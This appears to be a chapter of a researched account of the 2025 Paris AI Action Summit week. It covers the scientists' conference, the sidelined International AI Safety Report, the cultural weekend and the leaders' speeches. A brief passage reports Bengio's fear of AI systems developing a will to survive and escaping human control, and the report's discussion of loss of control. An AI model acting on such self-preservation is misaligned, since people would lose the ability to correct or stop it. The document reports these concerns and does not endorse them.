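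Much of the programme covered ordinary research. Candès, a Stanford statistician, presented a model for mathematical reasoning that rivalled established approaches with a thousandth of the training data. Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind described the history of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Francis Bach of Inria spoke on improving the type of model that generates images. In the symposium on trustworthy AI, speakers discussed bias, transparency and the privacy of personal data, according to École Polytechnique's *AI Summit* (2025). The British computer scientist Wendy Hall argued there that trust comes from keeping commitments. John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York who was in the audience, thought this a pointed remark in a week when several AI companies were publishing or updating safety commitments (McDermid, *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is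 a global problem*, 2025).

### How close is human-level AI?

The sharpest disagreement of the two days was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that would surpass humans in all areas. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were saying it was close. Jordan called such claims "hype and hysteria", according to an AFP report in the Kuwait Times, *Scientists' conference kicks off global AI summit in Paris*. He expected AGI to come some day but said that humans were still far smarter than machines.

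Jordan had two reasons, which Correia set out in *AI, Science, and Society*. First, large language models are scaled-up versions of earlier prediction systems, and in his view they still fell short of the human-like intelligence the field's founders had in mind. Second, a single all-knowing AI would not know what a particular person needs or wants in a given situation. The second argument bears more on whether such a system would be useful than on whether engineers can build one, so it is a weak reply to Altman and Amodei.

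Jordan instead wanted to build something like a market in which many people and machines deal with one another. Designing it would take a new discipline combining computer science, statistics and economics. He concluded that lawmakers should regulate AI systems "at the level of their equilibria" and leave the underlying algorithms alone. In economics, an equilibrium is the state a market settles into once everyone has adapted to everyone else. One of his examples was privacy, which people will partly give up for a benefit they value. He thought that knowing how much they will give up could help shape the rules. McDermid liked the lecture but wanted to add safety engineering, sociology and ethics to the list of disciplines, because the incidents that AI causes involve more than a bargain between two parties.

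LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that language models had the wrong foundations. A baby learns how the physical world behaves, remembers things and makes plans, he said, and these models do all of that badly. He wanted AI that builds its own representation of the world and uses it to reason. He also said that a four-year-old has already seen more data than developers use to train a language model. This supports his point that text provides too little information to learn from, but it does not show that children learn from less data. Xing, who heads the AI university in Abu Dhabi, argued similarly that no model could learn to swim or drive in traffic by predicting the next word. LeCun has since left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, and he still holds this view. In 2026 he said in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* that language models are "completely useless" for data from video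 and industrial sensors.

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, took the opposing view. He was part of the Friday afternoon plenaries. The day before, at the École Normale Supérieure (ENS) in central Paris, he had said he was terrified that humanity could disappear within ten years. He feared that people would lose control of AI systems that had developed a will to survive, and said he did not know how the world would get through this without government intervention. The Standard's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025) carries AFP's report of the speech.

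IP Paris nevertheless reported a consensus at the conference that AGI did not yet exist and might never come about as classically defined. The first claim is uncontroversial, but the second is hard to reconcile with what the speakers said, since even Jordan said that AGI would come. The account describes the contributions of thirteen speakers but omits Bengio, which makes the speakers seem more in agreement.

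### Democracy, open models and growth

Danielle Allen, a political philosopher at Harvard, thought the debate about safety was too narrow. She wanted people to ask how to design systems that serve citizens and strengthen democracy, and not to leave the answer to technical experts or the market. Schölkopf, a director at the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen, similarly said that engineers and companies should not be in charge of AI alone.

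Most of the scientists also favoured open models, as a way to stop a few large companies from gaining too much power. The host did not record anyone at Palaiseau raising the objection from Bletchley that nobody can take back a dangerous model after an open release. Alistair Knott, a computer scientist from Wellington who went to several events that week, noted that LeCun called AI regulation "medieval" and said Europe had nothing to offer cutting-edge research. Knott wrote in *What happened at the Paris AI Summit* that the conference seemed to him to have attracted more of the people who oppose regulation. Allen and Bengio were obvious exceptions.

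The economists differed mainly in emphasis. Brynjolfsson, of Stanford, said AI was already speeding up programming and research, but that the wider economy would grow only if governments invested in education and other public goods. Aghion, of the Collège de France, was more hopeful because he expected AI to help people discover new materials and design new products. He also had a direct connection to the summit team through Bouverot, with whom he had led the French government's AI commission.

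### From the lecture hall to the leaders

The French government had promised in its press kit that the week's discussions would "begin with science", with researchers presenting the latest "universally recognized" findings. At the opening, Coulhon told the scientists they were responsible for equipping world leaders with insights and questions from their field. But he told News Tank that the conference would stick to science, "without encroaching on the summit's geopolitical discussions". He said that talks by Aghion on the economy or Allen on work were still science, not politics.

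The two statements are compatible if the scientists were only supposed to inform the leaders in a general way. But Coulhon's line between science and politics was hard to maintain. Allen argued about who should govern AI, and LeCun attacked European law. That line also meant the conference had nothing definite to give the summit. IP Paris said the two days had "laid the groundwork" for the summit, but mentioned no joint recommendations and no one assigned to report to the Grand Palais.

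The leaders did get personal contact with scientists. Three French ministers came to Palaiseau: Chappaz, Philippe Baptiste (research) and Thani Mohamed Soilihi (the French-speaking world). Foreign embassies also took part. Knott listed LeCun, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao among the prominent researchers at the leaders' part of the summit. Hinton and two other Nobel laureates, the journalist Maria Ressa and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, were due to speak that week at an independent conference on safe and ethical AI. Heads of government could therefore have asked scientists for their opinions, but LeCun and Bengio would have given them very different ones.

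The timetable left only a weekend for the conference to affect the summit statement. The closing speech at Palaiseau was at half past six on Friday evening. By Monday morning, a leaked draft of the statement was being widely discussed at the Grand Palais, wrote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*. Transformer, the newsletter that had obtained the draft, later reported in *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* that the final text was identical. The conference and the statement shared some themes, such as sustainability, but the summit's working groups had been discussing these since the previous summer.

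### The International AI Safety Report

The leaders already had a scientific report written for them, which Bengio had been leading since Bletchley. An interim version was ready for Seoul, and the full one came out on 29 January 2025, eight days before the conference. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) credits 100 experts, with an advisory panel from 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD. The report sets out what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and how developers can reduce them.

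Peter Wildeford, an American forecaster and AI analyst, summarised the findings in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*. The experts thought future AI progress could be anything from slow to extremely rapid. They found evidence that AI was beginning to help with hacking and biological attacks, and discussed the possibility of humans permanently losing control of it. Methods for managing these risks were at an early stage but could improve.

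Chappaz praised the report in the UK government's press release and said that scientific research had to remain the "fundamental pillar" of work on AI safety. Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, announced in *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) that the report would inform the summit's discussions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, listed it among the summit's expected results.

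However, the official programme had no session for it. Neither the conference timetable nor the press kit nor the calendar of the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs lists one. Bengio's plenary at Palaiseau came closest because it was part of the official week, but the organisers listed it under his name alone. His launch event at the ENS was on 6 February, when the conference was already under way at Palaiseau.

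His other known slot was at an invitation-only side event on 11 February, after the leaders' session that morning. Renaissance Numérique's *AI Evaluation and Learning from High-Stakes Industries and Technologies* lists him as speaking from 17.45 to 17.55, before a panel with Microsoft, the OECD and a Singaporean official. The British government later stated that the report "was presented at the AI Action Summit", which is true only if the summit includes its side events.

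People who were there described the arrangement more harshly. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that discussion of the report had been "relegated to a back room", and Transformer's reporter used almost the same words. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet complained in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that the French had sidelined the report's hundred scientists in a hall hung with banners reading "AI Science, not Science Fiction". These critics all wanted a summit about safety, so their disappointment was predictable. Ó hÉigeartaigh went too far in saying that the organisers had "excised" risk, since McDermid, for example, sat on a panel about trust and industry commitments at the Grand Palais. But the critics' account of how the report was treated fits the published programmes. According to Knott, speakers at a workshop of the national AI safety institutes also said that the summit should have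 given the report more time. Knott pointed out that the summit statement does not mention it.

The French had given a reason in advance in their press kit, where they divided the work on trusted AI into science, solutions and standards. They credited Bletchley with starting the first of these, a solid scientific consensus, and Paris was supposed to move on to technical tools and common standards. A summary of the summit published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, likewise described the report as "somewhat out of kilter" with a meeting that "looked to tools not rules". It added that a former Chinese ambassador to the UK had suggested "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") for the report, which Wildeford put at 298 pages.

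The complaint about length is fair, but the other two arguments are weaker. Bengio wanted stricter rules, but his report proposed none. The leaders could hardly have dealt with the science already, because only an interim version of the report was available at the Seoul summit. McDermid, who had contributed to the report, said Bengio worried most about the pace of change, and that much had changed even in the few weeks since the writers finished in late 2024. The French could easily have included a brief presentation to the leaders.

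Bengio said afterwards on X that, given the science, world leaders needed to take the risks much more seriously, and that the summit had "missed this opportunity". Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI and had chaired a roundtable at Bletchley, was more content. She told Axios that the right people were in Paris and having the right conversations (*"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*, 2025).

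Despite the report's poor reception, a second edition appeared on 6 February 2026, written by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and more than a hundred other experts (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). Two weeks later, during the New Delhi summit, Bengio discussed the report in a session on the views of digital ministers, where the speakers included Josephine Teo of Singapore (Digital Watch, *AI Safety at the Global Level*).

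## The cultural weekend

On Saturday 8 February, the morning after the scientists finished at Palaiseau, AI Action Week moved to the François-Mitterrand site of the National Library of France (BnF) and the Conciergerie, both in Paris. The Ministry of Culture ran the weekend for the general public, with support from the Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs. The government had not originally planned it. Gauvin reported in *Un grand week-end culturel consacré à l'IA* that Rachida Dati, the culture minister, claimed the idea as her own in her opening speech and said Macron had agreed to it.

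According to Le Bonbon's *AI in the Service of Art* (2025), visitors had to reserve a free place at the library but could enter the Conciergerie without a reservation. The ministry first announced the Conciergerie exhibition for Sunday only, then opened it on both days.

### Why a summit needed a cultural weekend

Dati told the audience at the library that culture had never before been a theme in its own right at an international meeting on AI. None of the roundtables at Bletchley had dealt with it. According to the speech text published by the Ministry of Culture, she wanted to avoid both excessive pessimism and "naive enthusiasm". She said new technology had often helped artists, citing paint in tubes, which allowed the Impressionists to work outdoors. In the ministry's original announcement, she had put the opportunities first, saying the weekend should show a wide public what AI offers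 artists, without avoiding the risks.

She also called AI a lever of "cultural sovereignty" and said that French libraries and archives hold collections that AI developers need for training. Without them, models might leave out large parts of French heritage and the French language. The BnF and INA, the national broadcasting archive, had already joined the ARGIMI consortium for this purpose.

The ministry wanted to protect artists from companies that train models on their work, but it also wanted its own institutions to supply training material. Dati's solution was clearer rules for opening up works that are free of rights and guidelines on payment for the rest.

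### Saturday at the library

The library hosted debates, workshops and exhibitions all day and into the evening. The Ministry of Culture's *Le Week-end culturel de l'IA à la BnF* lists six round tables during the day and a seventh in the evening.

| Time | Subject | Speakers included |
|---|---|---|
| 9.30 | The main issues for culture | Composer Jean-Michel Jarre; heads of three authors' societies |
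| 11.30 | Heritage | Aline Magnien, former head of the state laboratory for historic monuments; Andrea Louis of Iconem, which makes 3D models of heritage sites |
| 14.00 | Generative AI and the news | Physicist Étienne Klein; cartoonist Kak; journalist Julien Pain |
| 15.15 | Genealogy | Demographer Lionel Kesztenbaum; Christopher Kermorvant of the company Teklia |
| 16.30 | Museums | Marion Carré of the start-up Ask Mona; Shah Faesal of India's culture ministry |
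| 17.45 | *Prompt*, a mini-series using AI on the channel Arte | Its creator, Jocelyn Collages, and producer, Christilla Huillard-Kann |
| 19.20 | Film-making | Elisha Karmitz of the cinema company mk2; Matthieu Lorrain of Google DeepMind |

The first round table was about copyright. Generative AI systems learn to produce text, images and music from huge numbers of existing works, and artists' organisations object that developers use these works without permission or payment. Three of the speakers headed societies that collect royalties for their members: Cécile Rap-Veber of Sacem (music), Marie-Anne Ferry-Fall of ADAGP (visual arts) and Pascal Rogard of SACD (drama). The others were Jarre, the video artist Justine Emard and Alexandra Bensamoun, a specialist in copyright law. The organisers also planned to put the panel's questions to two AI models and show their answers on screens in the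 auditorium.

Jarre called AI a kind of muse. He was building a system with the record label BMG that would learn from his music and help him compose more. His project is an easy case for copyright law because he supplies the training material himself. Ferry-Fall cited an internal survey in which 40 per cent of authors had already tried AI software, compared with 23 per cent of people in France. Sixty per cent found the results impressive, but 85 per cent were worried about the future of AI.

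Rogard was harsher, calling the AI companies a "band of thieves", according to L'Œil de la Photographie's *Culture and AI, the big issues*. The ministry's account of the weekend, *Culture et IA*, leaves this out and quotes a milder remark, in which he objected to the word "harvesting" for what the companies do online and pointed out that a farmer harvests his own field, not his neighbour's.

The society heads all said they had nothing against innovation. Rogard praised Netflix for investing heavily in French productions, and Rap-Veber thought the successful regulation of streaming showed what was possible. Bensamoun summed up the demands as authorisation, remuneration and transparency from developers about their training data. She was working on the question of remuneration on behalf of an official advisory council on copyright.

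Nobody from an AI company was on the panel to reply or defend how their models are trained, but some of these companies had contributed to exhibits elsewhere in the building. Meta supported *Deep Diving*, a digital artwork by Ruben Fro and Mehdi Mejri about the automatic system that carries documents through the library's towers. Microsoft had worked with Iconem and the Vatican on a 3D model of St Peter's Basilica, which visitors could explore.

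The session on genealogy covered a less controversial use of AI, since old census lists have no author to pay. In a project called Socface, French researchers and archivists are using software to transcribe the handwritten lists of names from every census between 1836 and 1936, which archives had already scanned. The database should have several hundred million entries, though many people must appear more than once because they were counted in successive censuses. Families can use it to trace ancestors, and researchers to study how the French population changed. The ministry said that nobody had ever attempted an AI project on archives of this size.

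The heritage and museum sessions had similar examples. Specialists had used a digital copy of Notre-Dame to identify stones from the rubble of its arches and return them, virtually, to their original positions. Ask Mona had just agreed with OpenAI and the Palace of Versailles to let visitors talk to the statues in the gardens through their phones. Faesal said India had 1,200 museums for 900 million internet users, and argued that AI could help make access to culture more equal.

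At seven in the evening, mk2 showed winning short films from the Artefact AI Film Festival, which accepts only films whose makers used generative AI at every stage. Its first edition attracted 250 entries, and the director Jean-Pierre Jeunet chaired the jury. Raphaël Frydman, who won with *La vie quand t'AI mort*, said in the discussion that it was "quite dizzying" to make images alone when filmmaking is usually collective. Lorrain expected ordinary films to continue alongside films that use AI where it adds something. Pauline Augrain of the CNC, the state film agency, said that people were already using AI throughout the industry and that her agency had set up an observatory to study it. She was particularly interested in its effect on jobs. The organisers left time at the end for the audience to join in.

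### Making the technology less mysterious

The workshops did more than the speeches to explain how AI works. Universcience, the public body that runs two science museums in Paris, used small round robots to show teenagers that AI depends on probabilities. The robots start untrained and gradually become more likely to take certain actions. Children aged six to ten could use an image generator to make a card game about Greek heroes, and anyone could speak into an old telephone and see their words turned into a picture.

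At the stand for Compar:IA, a government website, visitors put the same question to different language models and voted for the answer they preferred. The ministry built the site because developers train most models mainly on English, which gives their answers a linguistic and cultural bias. It wanted users to become more critical and planned to use their votes to improve future models in French.

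Other attractions were closer to entertainment. The broadcaster TV5Monde had a chatbot that imitated famous dead people, including King Francis I and the novelist Marguerite Duras. Radio France Internationale broadcast from a temporary studio for most of the day. Cartooning for Peace, an association of press cartoonists, exhibited drawings about AI from around the world. Its president, Kak, said an image generator he had tested took less than ten minutes to produce an illustration but did much worse at a cartoon about the news.

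### *Machina Sapiens* at the Conciergerie

The exhibition *Machina Sapiens* showed about twenty works by French and international artists in the Conciergerie's Gothic halls. Franck Bauchard curated it, and the state art collection lent two of the works, by Raphaël Dallaporta and Hanako Murakami, according to Jean-Kenta Gauthier's *Machina Sapiens* (2025).

The Ministry of Culture's *Le Week-end culturel de l'IA à la Conciergerie* describes three parts. The first, "Log In!", was about everyday encounters with machines, such as facial recognition and the puzzles websites use to check that a visitor is human. The second presented AI as a system of people, machines, infrastructure and data. The third drew on science fiction.

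For *Qui est là ?* ("Who is there?"), Albertine Meunier had connected an old typewriter to an image generator. Augustin Christakis, an art history student, typed "plane" and watched a picture appear, first as a negative and then as an aircraft in the colours of a nonexistent airline. Emard had trained a neural network on a scientific database of the Chauvet cave, which has some of the oldest known paintings. The network produced new prehistoric images, and she chose which ones to show.

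Dati had told the opening audience that the exhibition proved an extraordinary "synergy" between art and AI. Some of the works were more critical. In *Everything is real*, Stéphane Degoutin and Gwenola Wagon exaggerated the biases of AI-generated pictures, with very red apples and relentlessly smiling volunteers. Iyo Bissek's video *Ensauvager le jardin* dealt with colonial domination. The ministry published a comment from a 94-year-old visitor called Pierre, who found the exhibition admirable and a little incomprehensible, and wondered how much energy the images had taken to make.

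On Sunday afternoon visitors could meet three of the weekend's artists: Léa Collet, the writer and director Rocio Berenguer, and Jarre. Dati and Chappaz planned to tour the exhibition that afternoon with young people from a training course at INA.

### How many people came

The ministry published only one attendance figure, "more than 14,000 visitors", and no separate figure for the library. The number appears in its account of the Conciergerie, so it probably covers the exhibition alone, although it could be a total for the weekend. Either way, the cultural weekend drew far more people than the science days, which had 3,800 participants, or the Grand Palais, where Pillaudin (2025), in *Sommet IA*, counted about 1,500 guests. The comparison is a little unfair to the other events, because visitors to the Conciergerie needed no invitation and could stay for just ten minutes.

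### Protests before and after the weekend

Artists' organisations objected in the days before the weekend and on the Monday after it. Neither the ministry nor the press reports by Gauvin and Pillaudin mention a protest at the library or the Conciergerie.

The most moderate groups wanted to influence the summit from inside. Six French organisations of authors and performers welcomed it in an open letter, SGDL's *Sommet de l'intelligence artificielle*, but called training on their members' work without consent an unacceptable violation. The heads of two of the six, Sacem and ADAGP, then repeated the argument on the official panel at the library. On 7 February, 38 cultural organisations from around the world made a similar appeal, which UPFI, the French record producers' association, published in *Sommet de l'IA* (2025). They noted that leaders would be discussing intellectual property at this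 level for the first time.

A second group rejected the summit altogether. The philosopher Éric Sadin and the National Union of Journalists organised a "counter-summit" on 10 February at the Théâtre de la Concorde, about 400 metres from the Grand Palais. Sadin told Green Left that the union's support had been decisive. He wanted people from many professions to describe their experience of AI, and about thirty spoke. The actor Vincent Elbaz said that scripts partly written by ChatGPT were already circulating, and admitted to appearing in films that used AI for some scenes.

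Nineteen organisations, including associations of translators, illustrators, screenwriters and photographers, backed the counter-summit in Intersyndicale artistes-auteur·ices' *Nous soutenons le contre-sommet de l'IA* (2025). They accused the official summit of promoting AI uncritically and complained of the "plundering" of artists' work. Rap-Veber had used the same word at the library two days earlier. The collecting societies and the counter-summit's supporters largely agreed about what the AI companies had done, but the societies wanted a licensing market, while the supporters opposed the industrial logic behind the technology.

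Pillaudin regretted that nobody from the contemporary art world came to the counter-summit. One possible reason is that some visual artists, including those at the Conciergerie, use AI as a new medium, whereas translators and illustrators can lose commissions to it. But a union of sculptors and visual artists was among the counter-summit's supporters.

### What reached the Grand Palais

Dati brought the weekend's main theme to the summit by arranging a round table there on AI, creation and information for the Monday morning. Some of the art also reached the summit, where large screens above the guests showed works that artists had made with AI, selected by the curator Dominique Moulon. Sabrina Ratté had work both there and at the Conciergerie.

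Pillaudin nevertheless thought culture had served mainly as a backdrop to investment announcements. The ministry's most concrete announcement that Monday was HeritageWatch AI, a fund to predict and analyse threats to heritage sites from war, natural disasters and climate change. Microsoft promised $750,000 over four years and the Geneva foundation ALIPH another $250,000. The fund continued the weekend's discussion of heritage but did nothing for artists who wanted payment.

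At the library, Dati had promised a national consultation on an "ethical market" that would respect copyright. On 23 April she and Chappaz announced the start of talks between generative AI developers and rights holders from culture and the media, according to the Ministry of Culture's *Lancement d'une concertation*. The companies missing from Saturday's copyright panel would now have to discuss copyright with the people who had been on it.

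## The two days at the Grand Palais

The AI Action Summit itself began on Monday 10 February, after the cultural weekend, with the forum at the Grand Palais. The leaders' session followed in the same building on Tuesday morning. At both, speakers mainly addressed an audience. Most of the meetings where leaders could argue with one another or with company heads took place at the Élysée Palace and the American ambassador's residence next door.

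| Time | Place | Event | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday morning | Grand Palais | Opening of the forum | Speeches |
| Monday, all day | Grand Palais | Sessions on the summit's five themes | Talks, panels, workshops, stands |
| Monday | Élysée | Macron's meetings with AI investors and with European leaders and company heads | Closed meetings |
| Monday, about 17.00 to 18.00 | Grand Palais | Demonstrations and Macron's closing speech | Speeches |
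| Monday, from about 20.30 | Élysée | Dinner for leaders and company heads | Closed dinner with speeches |
| Tuesday morning to early afternoon | Grand Palais | Leaders' session | Speeches, open to the press |
| Tuesday, 13.08 | Élysée | Lunch of Macron and Vance | Closed meeting |
| Tuesday, about 15.15 | US ambassador's residence | Vance with von der Leyen | Closed after opening remarks |
| Tuesday, about 16.30 | US ambassador's residence | Vance with Modi | Closed after a short press visit |

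### The forum on Monday

Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy, opened the forum with Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. According to China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025), Bouverot told the guests that it was high time to move "from science fiction to the real world of application of AI". She also warned that AI's effect on the environment was unsustainable on its current course.

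After the opening, sessions ran in different parts of the building, on subjects that followed the work of the five contact groups. Maddyness also listed cyberattacks, misinformation and the risks of AI among the day's topics, though risk was only one subject among many.

The European Commission planned two sessions through its AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI Act. One was a panel on trustworthy AI, with news of the code of practice being drafted for developers of general-purpose models. The other was a workshop on "AI factories", publicly funded supercomputing centres for start-ups and researchers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, was due to speak at both. The panels on culture, international governance and industry commitments took place on the same day, and the teams from the "AI Convergence" challenges presented their results.

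Some speakers were critical. Christy Hoffman, who heads UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, warned that AI could raise productivity and still make societies more unequal. Other participants used the forum to launch projects, including ROOST, a group backed by OpenAI, Discord and Roblox that develops free tools for finding and reporting images of child sexual abuse.

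The organisers kept the best-known companies for the end of the afternoon. Patrick Pérez, who leads the Paris research laboratory Kyutai, was to demonstrate Hibiki, a new model for simultaneous translation. Sundar Pichai of Google, John Elkann of the carmaker Stellantis and Arthur Mensch of Mistral were also on the list. Macron, who spoke after them, announced that Peugeot and Citroën, two Stellantis brands, had just finalised an agreement with Mistral. Pichai acknowledged that AI had risks but said the biggest was missing out.

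### Macron's closing speech

Macron closed the forum at about half past five, or at five according to the culture minister's diary. He began in French and soon changed to English. He thanked the audience for its commitment and spent most of the speech, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Macron, 2025), on reasons to invest in France. He said that the country trains many specialists, that its local authorities had identified 35 sites for data centres, and that it had spare electricity, mostly nuclear, having exported 90 terawatt-hours the year before. He adapted Donald Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill" to tell companies that in France they could simply "plug, baby, plug".

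He admitted that Europe was usually too slow and said investors had told him so again that day. He said he had promised them a "Notre-Dame de Paris strategy", named after the rapid restoration of the cathedral. As it had for the cathedral, the state would set a deadline, simplify procedures and put one person in charge, this time for data centres and for permission to bring AI products to market.

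Macron promised to protect copyright, human creativity and children. Laura Caroli of CSIS noticed that he described the European model in these terms and left out fundamental rights, safety and trustworthiness, which the Commission had emphasised since 2020. That is fair about this speech, but Macron was addressing entrepreneurs and investors and said he would come back to "smart regulation" and the public interest with the leaders the next day. It is harder to explain why he said that people had to choose Europe and France for AI and that "this is exactly what this summit is about". This was an odd thing for the co-chair of an international meeting to say, even if he also wanted to work with American, Chinese and Indian companies.

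The day ended with a work made with AI by the artist Agoria.

### How many people were there, and who could watch

The ITU put attendance on the first day at almost 1,000 people from business, government and civil society, while Pillaudin's figure was about 1,500 guests. The two may have counted different groups, since the French government had also invited researchers, artists and journalists to the forum.

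Few national leaders seem to have spent February 10 at the Grand Palais. JD Vance's movements that day are the best documented because a journalist travelling with him sent regular notes to the rest of the press. These notes, *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of February 10, 2025* (Sanger, 2025), record that he landed at Orly airport just before nine in the morning and arrived at the Élysée in the evening. They mention no visit to the Grand Palais in between.

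People without an invitation could follow the summit online through a link on the website of the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs. The leaders' speeches on Tuesday were open to cameras, and the Commission put recordings in its public archive, so the public could see more of the leaders in Paris than at Bletchley. But Macron's meetings at the Élysée were as private as the Bletchley roundtables, and unlike at Bletchley, no chairs reported on them afterwards.

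### Investors, European leaders and company heads

Macron held several smaller meetings on Monday. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that he was due to see Zhang Guoqing, China's vice premier, that day and Vance the next. A photograph in Deccan Herald's *PM Modi greeted by 'friend' President Macron in Paris* (2025) shows Macron and Modi on the day of a meeting with international AI investors at the Élysée. That meeting was probably where Macron heard the complaints about slow procedures that he mentioned in his speech.

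The largest of these meetings brought together European leaders and the heads of European companies. More than 60 companies had formed the EU AI Champions Initiative, an alliance to speed up the development and use of AI in Europe, and they presented it at the Élysée. Agence Europe's *60 major companies join forces to help European AI take off* lists the audience as Macron, 15 other heads of state or government and von der Leyen. Tech Monitor gave the number of countries as 17, but it may have counted the EU as one.

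The alliance included Airbus, ASML, Siemens, Volkswagen and several banks, as well as start-ups such as Mistral and Black Forest Labs. It was a very different group from the frontier AI developers that had met Sunak at Bletchley, and most of the large European companies in it were potential users of AI. Belga's *European tech leaders unite for 150bn euro AI investment* lists their requests as simpler rules, easier data sharing, investment incentives and campaigns to build public trust. The companies and politicians then held talks.

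Only one contribution to this closed meeting is public at any length. The Commission published *Speech by President von der Leyen at the European working meeting*, in which she thanked Macron for a chance to "coordinate among us, Europeans". She noted that Mistral and the defence company Helsing were present. She said seven of the 12 planned AI factories were already running and the next step would be much larger "gigafactories" for training very large models. She compared these to CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, where scientists from many countries share equipment none of them could afford alone. The projects would need more capital, which was left for the next day.

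So even this meeting began with a prepared speech, and von der Leyen used much of the same material in public on Tuesday. In the closed meeting she did not mention regulation, the companies' first request, but on Tuesday she promised to cut red tape. The Commission was already planning three packages to simplify EU rules in 2025, though none was directly about AI, and Macron had publicly asked for simpler rules on Monday afternoon. The change was therefore probably not due to the company heads alone.

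### The dinner at the Élysée

The dinner guests were heads of state and government, leaders of international organisations, chief executives of major AI companies and a few others, according to *AI is writing the code for humanity in this century*, an account on PMIndia, the website of the Indian Prime Minister's office. Those invited included Modi, Vance, Zhang, von der Leyen and UN Secretary-General António Guterres. In the Indian account, the dinner opened the summit's "High-Level Segment", which continued with the leaders' session the next morning.

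The Commission and the United Nations' *Activities of Secretary-General in France, 10-12 February* called the evening a "working dinner", while the American press heard that it would be informal. Vance arrived by car at 8.26 p.m.

People remember the dinner for how Vance left. Dominique Seux, the only French journalist there, told The Telegraph that Vance left when Zhang "began praising trade and the UN". Seux thought Vance took the speech as "pure anti-Trumpism". This account comes third hand, through Harici's *US-China tensions rise at AI summit as JD Vance leaves dinner*. Worldcrunch, however, reports that Vance left just before Zhang began. Seux's account is the better evidence because he was there, though he could only infer the motive. His description of the speech also fits Zhang's public message in Paris, that China was willing to work with other countries on AI development and safety.

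When Vance and Modi met the following afternoon, Modi called the dinner "a very good get together" and Vance agreed that it had been very nice. They said this in front of reporters, so it is a poor guide to what anyone had discussed. The guests at the Élysée also listened to speeches over dinner, and the governments shared the evening with company heads.

### Who sat in the leaders' session

On Tuesday morning, heads of state and government, ministers and leaders of international organisations gathered at the Grand Palais with scientists and senior guests from companies and civil society. The published programme listed no smaller session for leaders like the one Sunak chaired at Bletchley.

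The mixed audience affected the speeches. Von der Leyen greeted presidents, prime ministers and "Your Serene Highness", a title held by the ruling princes of Monaco and Liechtenstein, and also spoke directly to the entrepreneurs, researchers and investors in the hall. Guterres (2025), in *Secretary-General, at Action Summit, urges working together so AI expedites sustainable development*, asked the leaders to look at the world beyond the room.

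### The speeches

Vance arrived shortly before ten. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, and Clara Chappaz, the AI minister, greeted him, and he talked to participants outside the hall before going in. In *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of February 11, 2025*, Sanger (2025) described a brief talk by Macron and then a much longer one by Modi. Vance took the stage at 10.50 and had finished by 11.16, when Sanger sent his notes. Von der Leyen spoke next, for just under 12 minutes. Guterres also spoke that morning, and Macron gave the closing address.

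Modi began by describing an experiment with an AI app. It can explain a medical report in plain language, he said, but if asked for a picture of a person writing with their left hand, it will probably show the right, because right-handed people dominate the training data. In the text published by PMIndia, he then asked for common standards and for access to computing power, data and talent in the Global South. He also said AI had to become more efficient, noting that the human brain uses less power than most light bulbs. The address was short, though longer than Macron's introduction. It has about 750 words and probably took around ten minutes.

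Vance had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, Nover (2025) reported in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*. He said that the United States would keep its lead in everything from chips to language models, that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry, and that EU laws on online platforms and privacy burdened American companies. Without naming China, he also warned other countries against cheap technology from authoritarian regimes. Hallam reported him as saying that relying on it meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

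Von der Leyen (2025), in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, argued that Europe had not lost the AI race, because the race had only begun and most industries had hardly started using AI. She wanted Europe to focus on industrial uses, cooperation and open-source models, and announced new EU money for AI investment.

Vance did not hear this, since he left after his own speech. Caroli saw his departure as a clear symbol of how far apart the United States and the EU were on AI policy. He did not need to leave early for lunch, as his car did not enter the Élysée until 1:08 p.m. But he met von der Leyen that afternoon, so he was not refusing to talk to her.

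Von der Leyen's speech barely responded to Vance's, and reads as if she had written it before hearing his. heise's *AI summit in Paris* noted that she did not address his criticism and concentrated on investment. She did briefly defend the AI Act, saying that one set of safety rules for 450 million people was better for business than 27 national ones, before conceding that the EU had to make things easier.

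Guterres disagreed with Vance more fundamentally. He told the leaders that AI was becoming concentrated in a few companies and countries, while most developing nations were "left out in the cold". Modi made a similar argument about access, but he put more emphasis on what India could offer other countries and less on how little many of them had.

Macron tried to combine the different positions in his closing address. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *REPLAY* summarised his three messages as faster innovation, more trust and international governance. He agreed that there was too much red tape, but said people would reject AI if they could not trust it. According to Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*, he wanted a framework to protect privacy and creativity and prevent anyone from using AI for mass control. He had postponed this part of his argument on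 Monday, and the American vice president had left before he made it.

Modi then gave a concluding address as co-chair, and India confirmed that it would host the next summit. The meeting closed in the early afternoon with a joint statement that the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

### How much of it was discussion?

Recordings in the European Commission's video archive suggest that the leaders' session was a series of speeches, with no time for questions or exchanges between speakers. The longest recording lasts an hour and eight minutes. It is almost certainly made up of the archive's four shorter clips, because their combined length matches it to within a second. One clip contains only von der Leyen's speech, so the other three, which last between 14 and 22 minutes, probably contain one speech each as well. The archive covers only part of the morning, but nothing in the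 published programme suggests that the rest was different.

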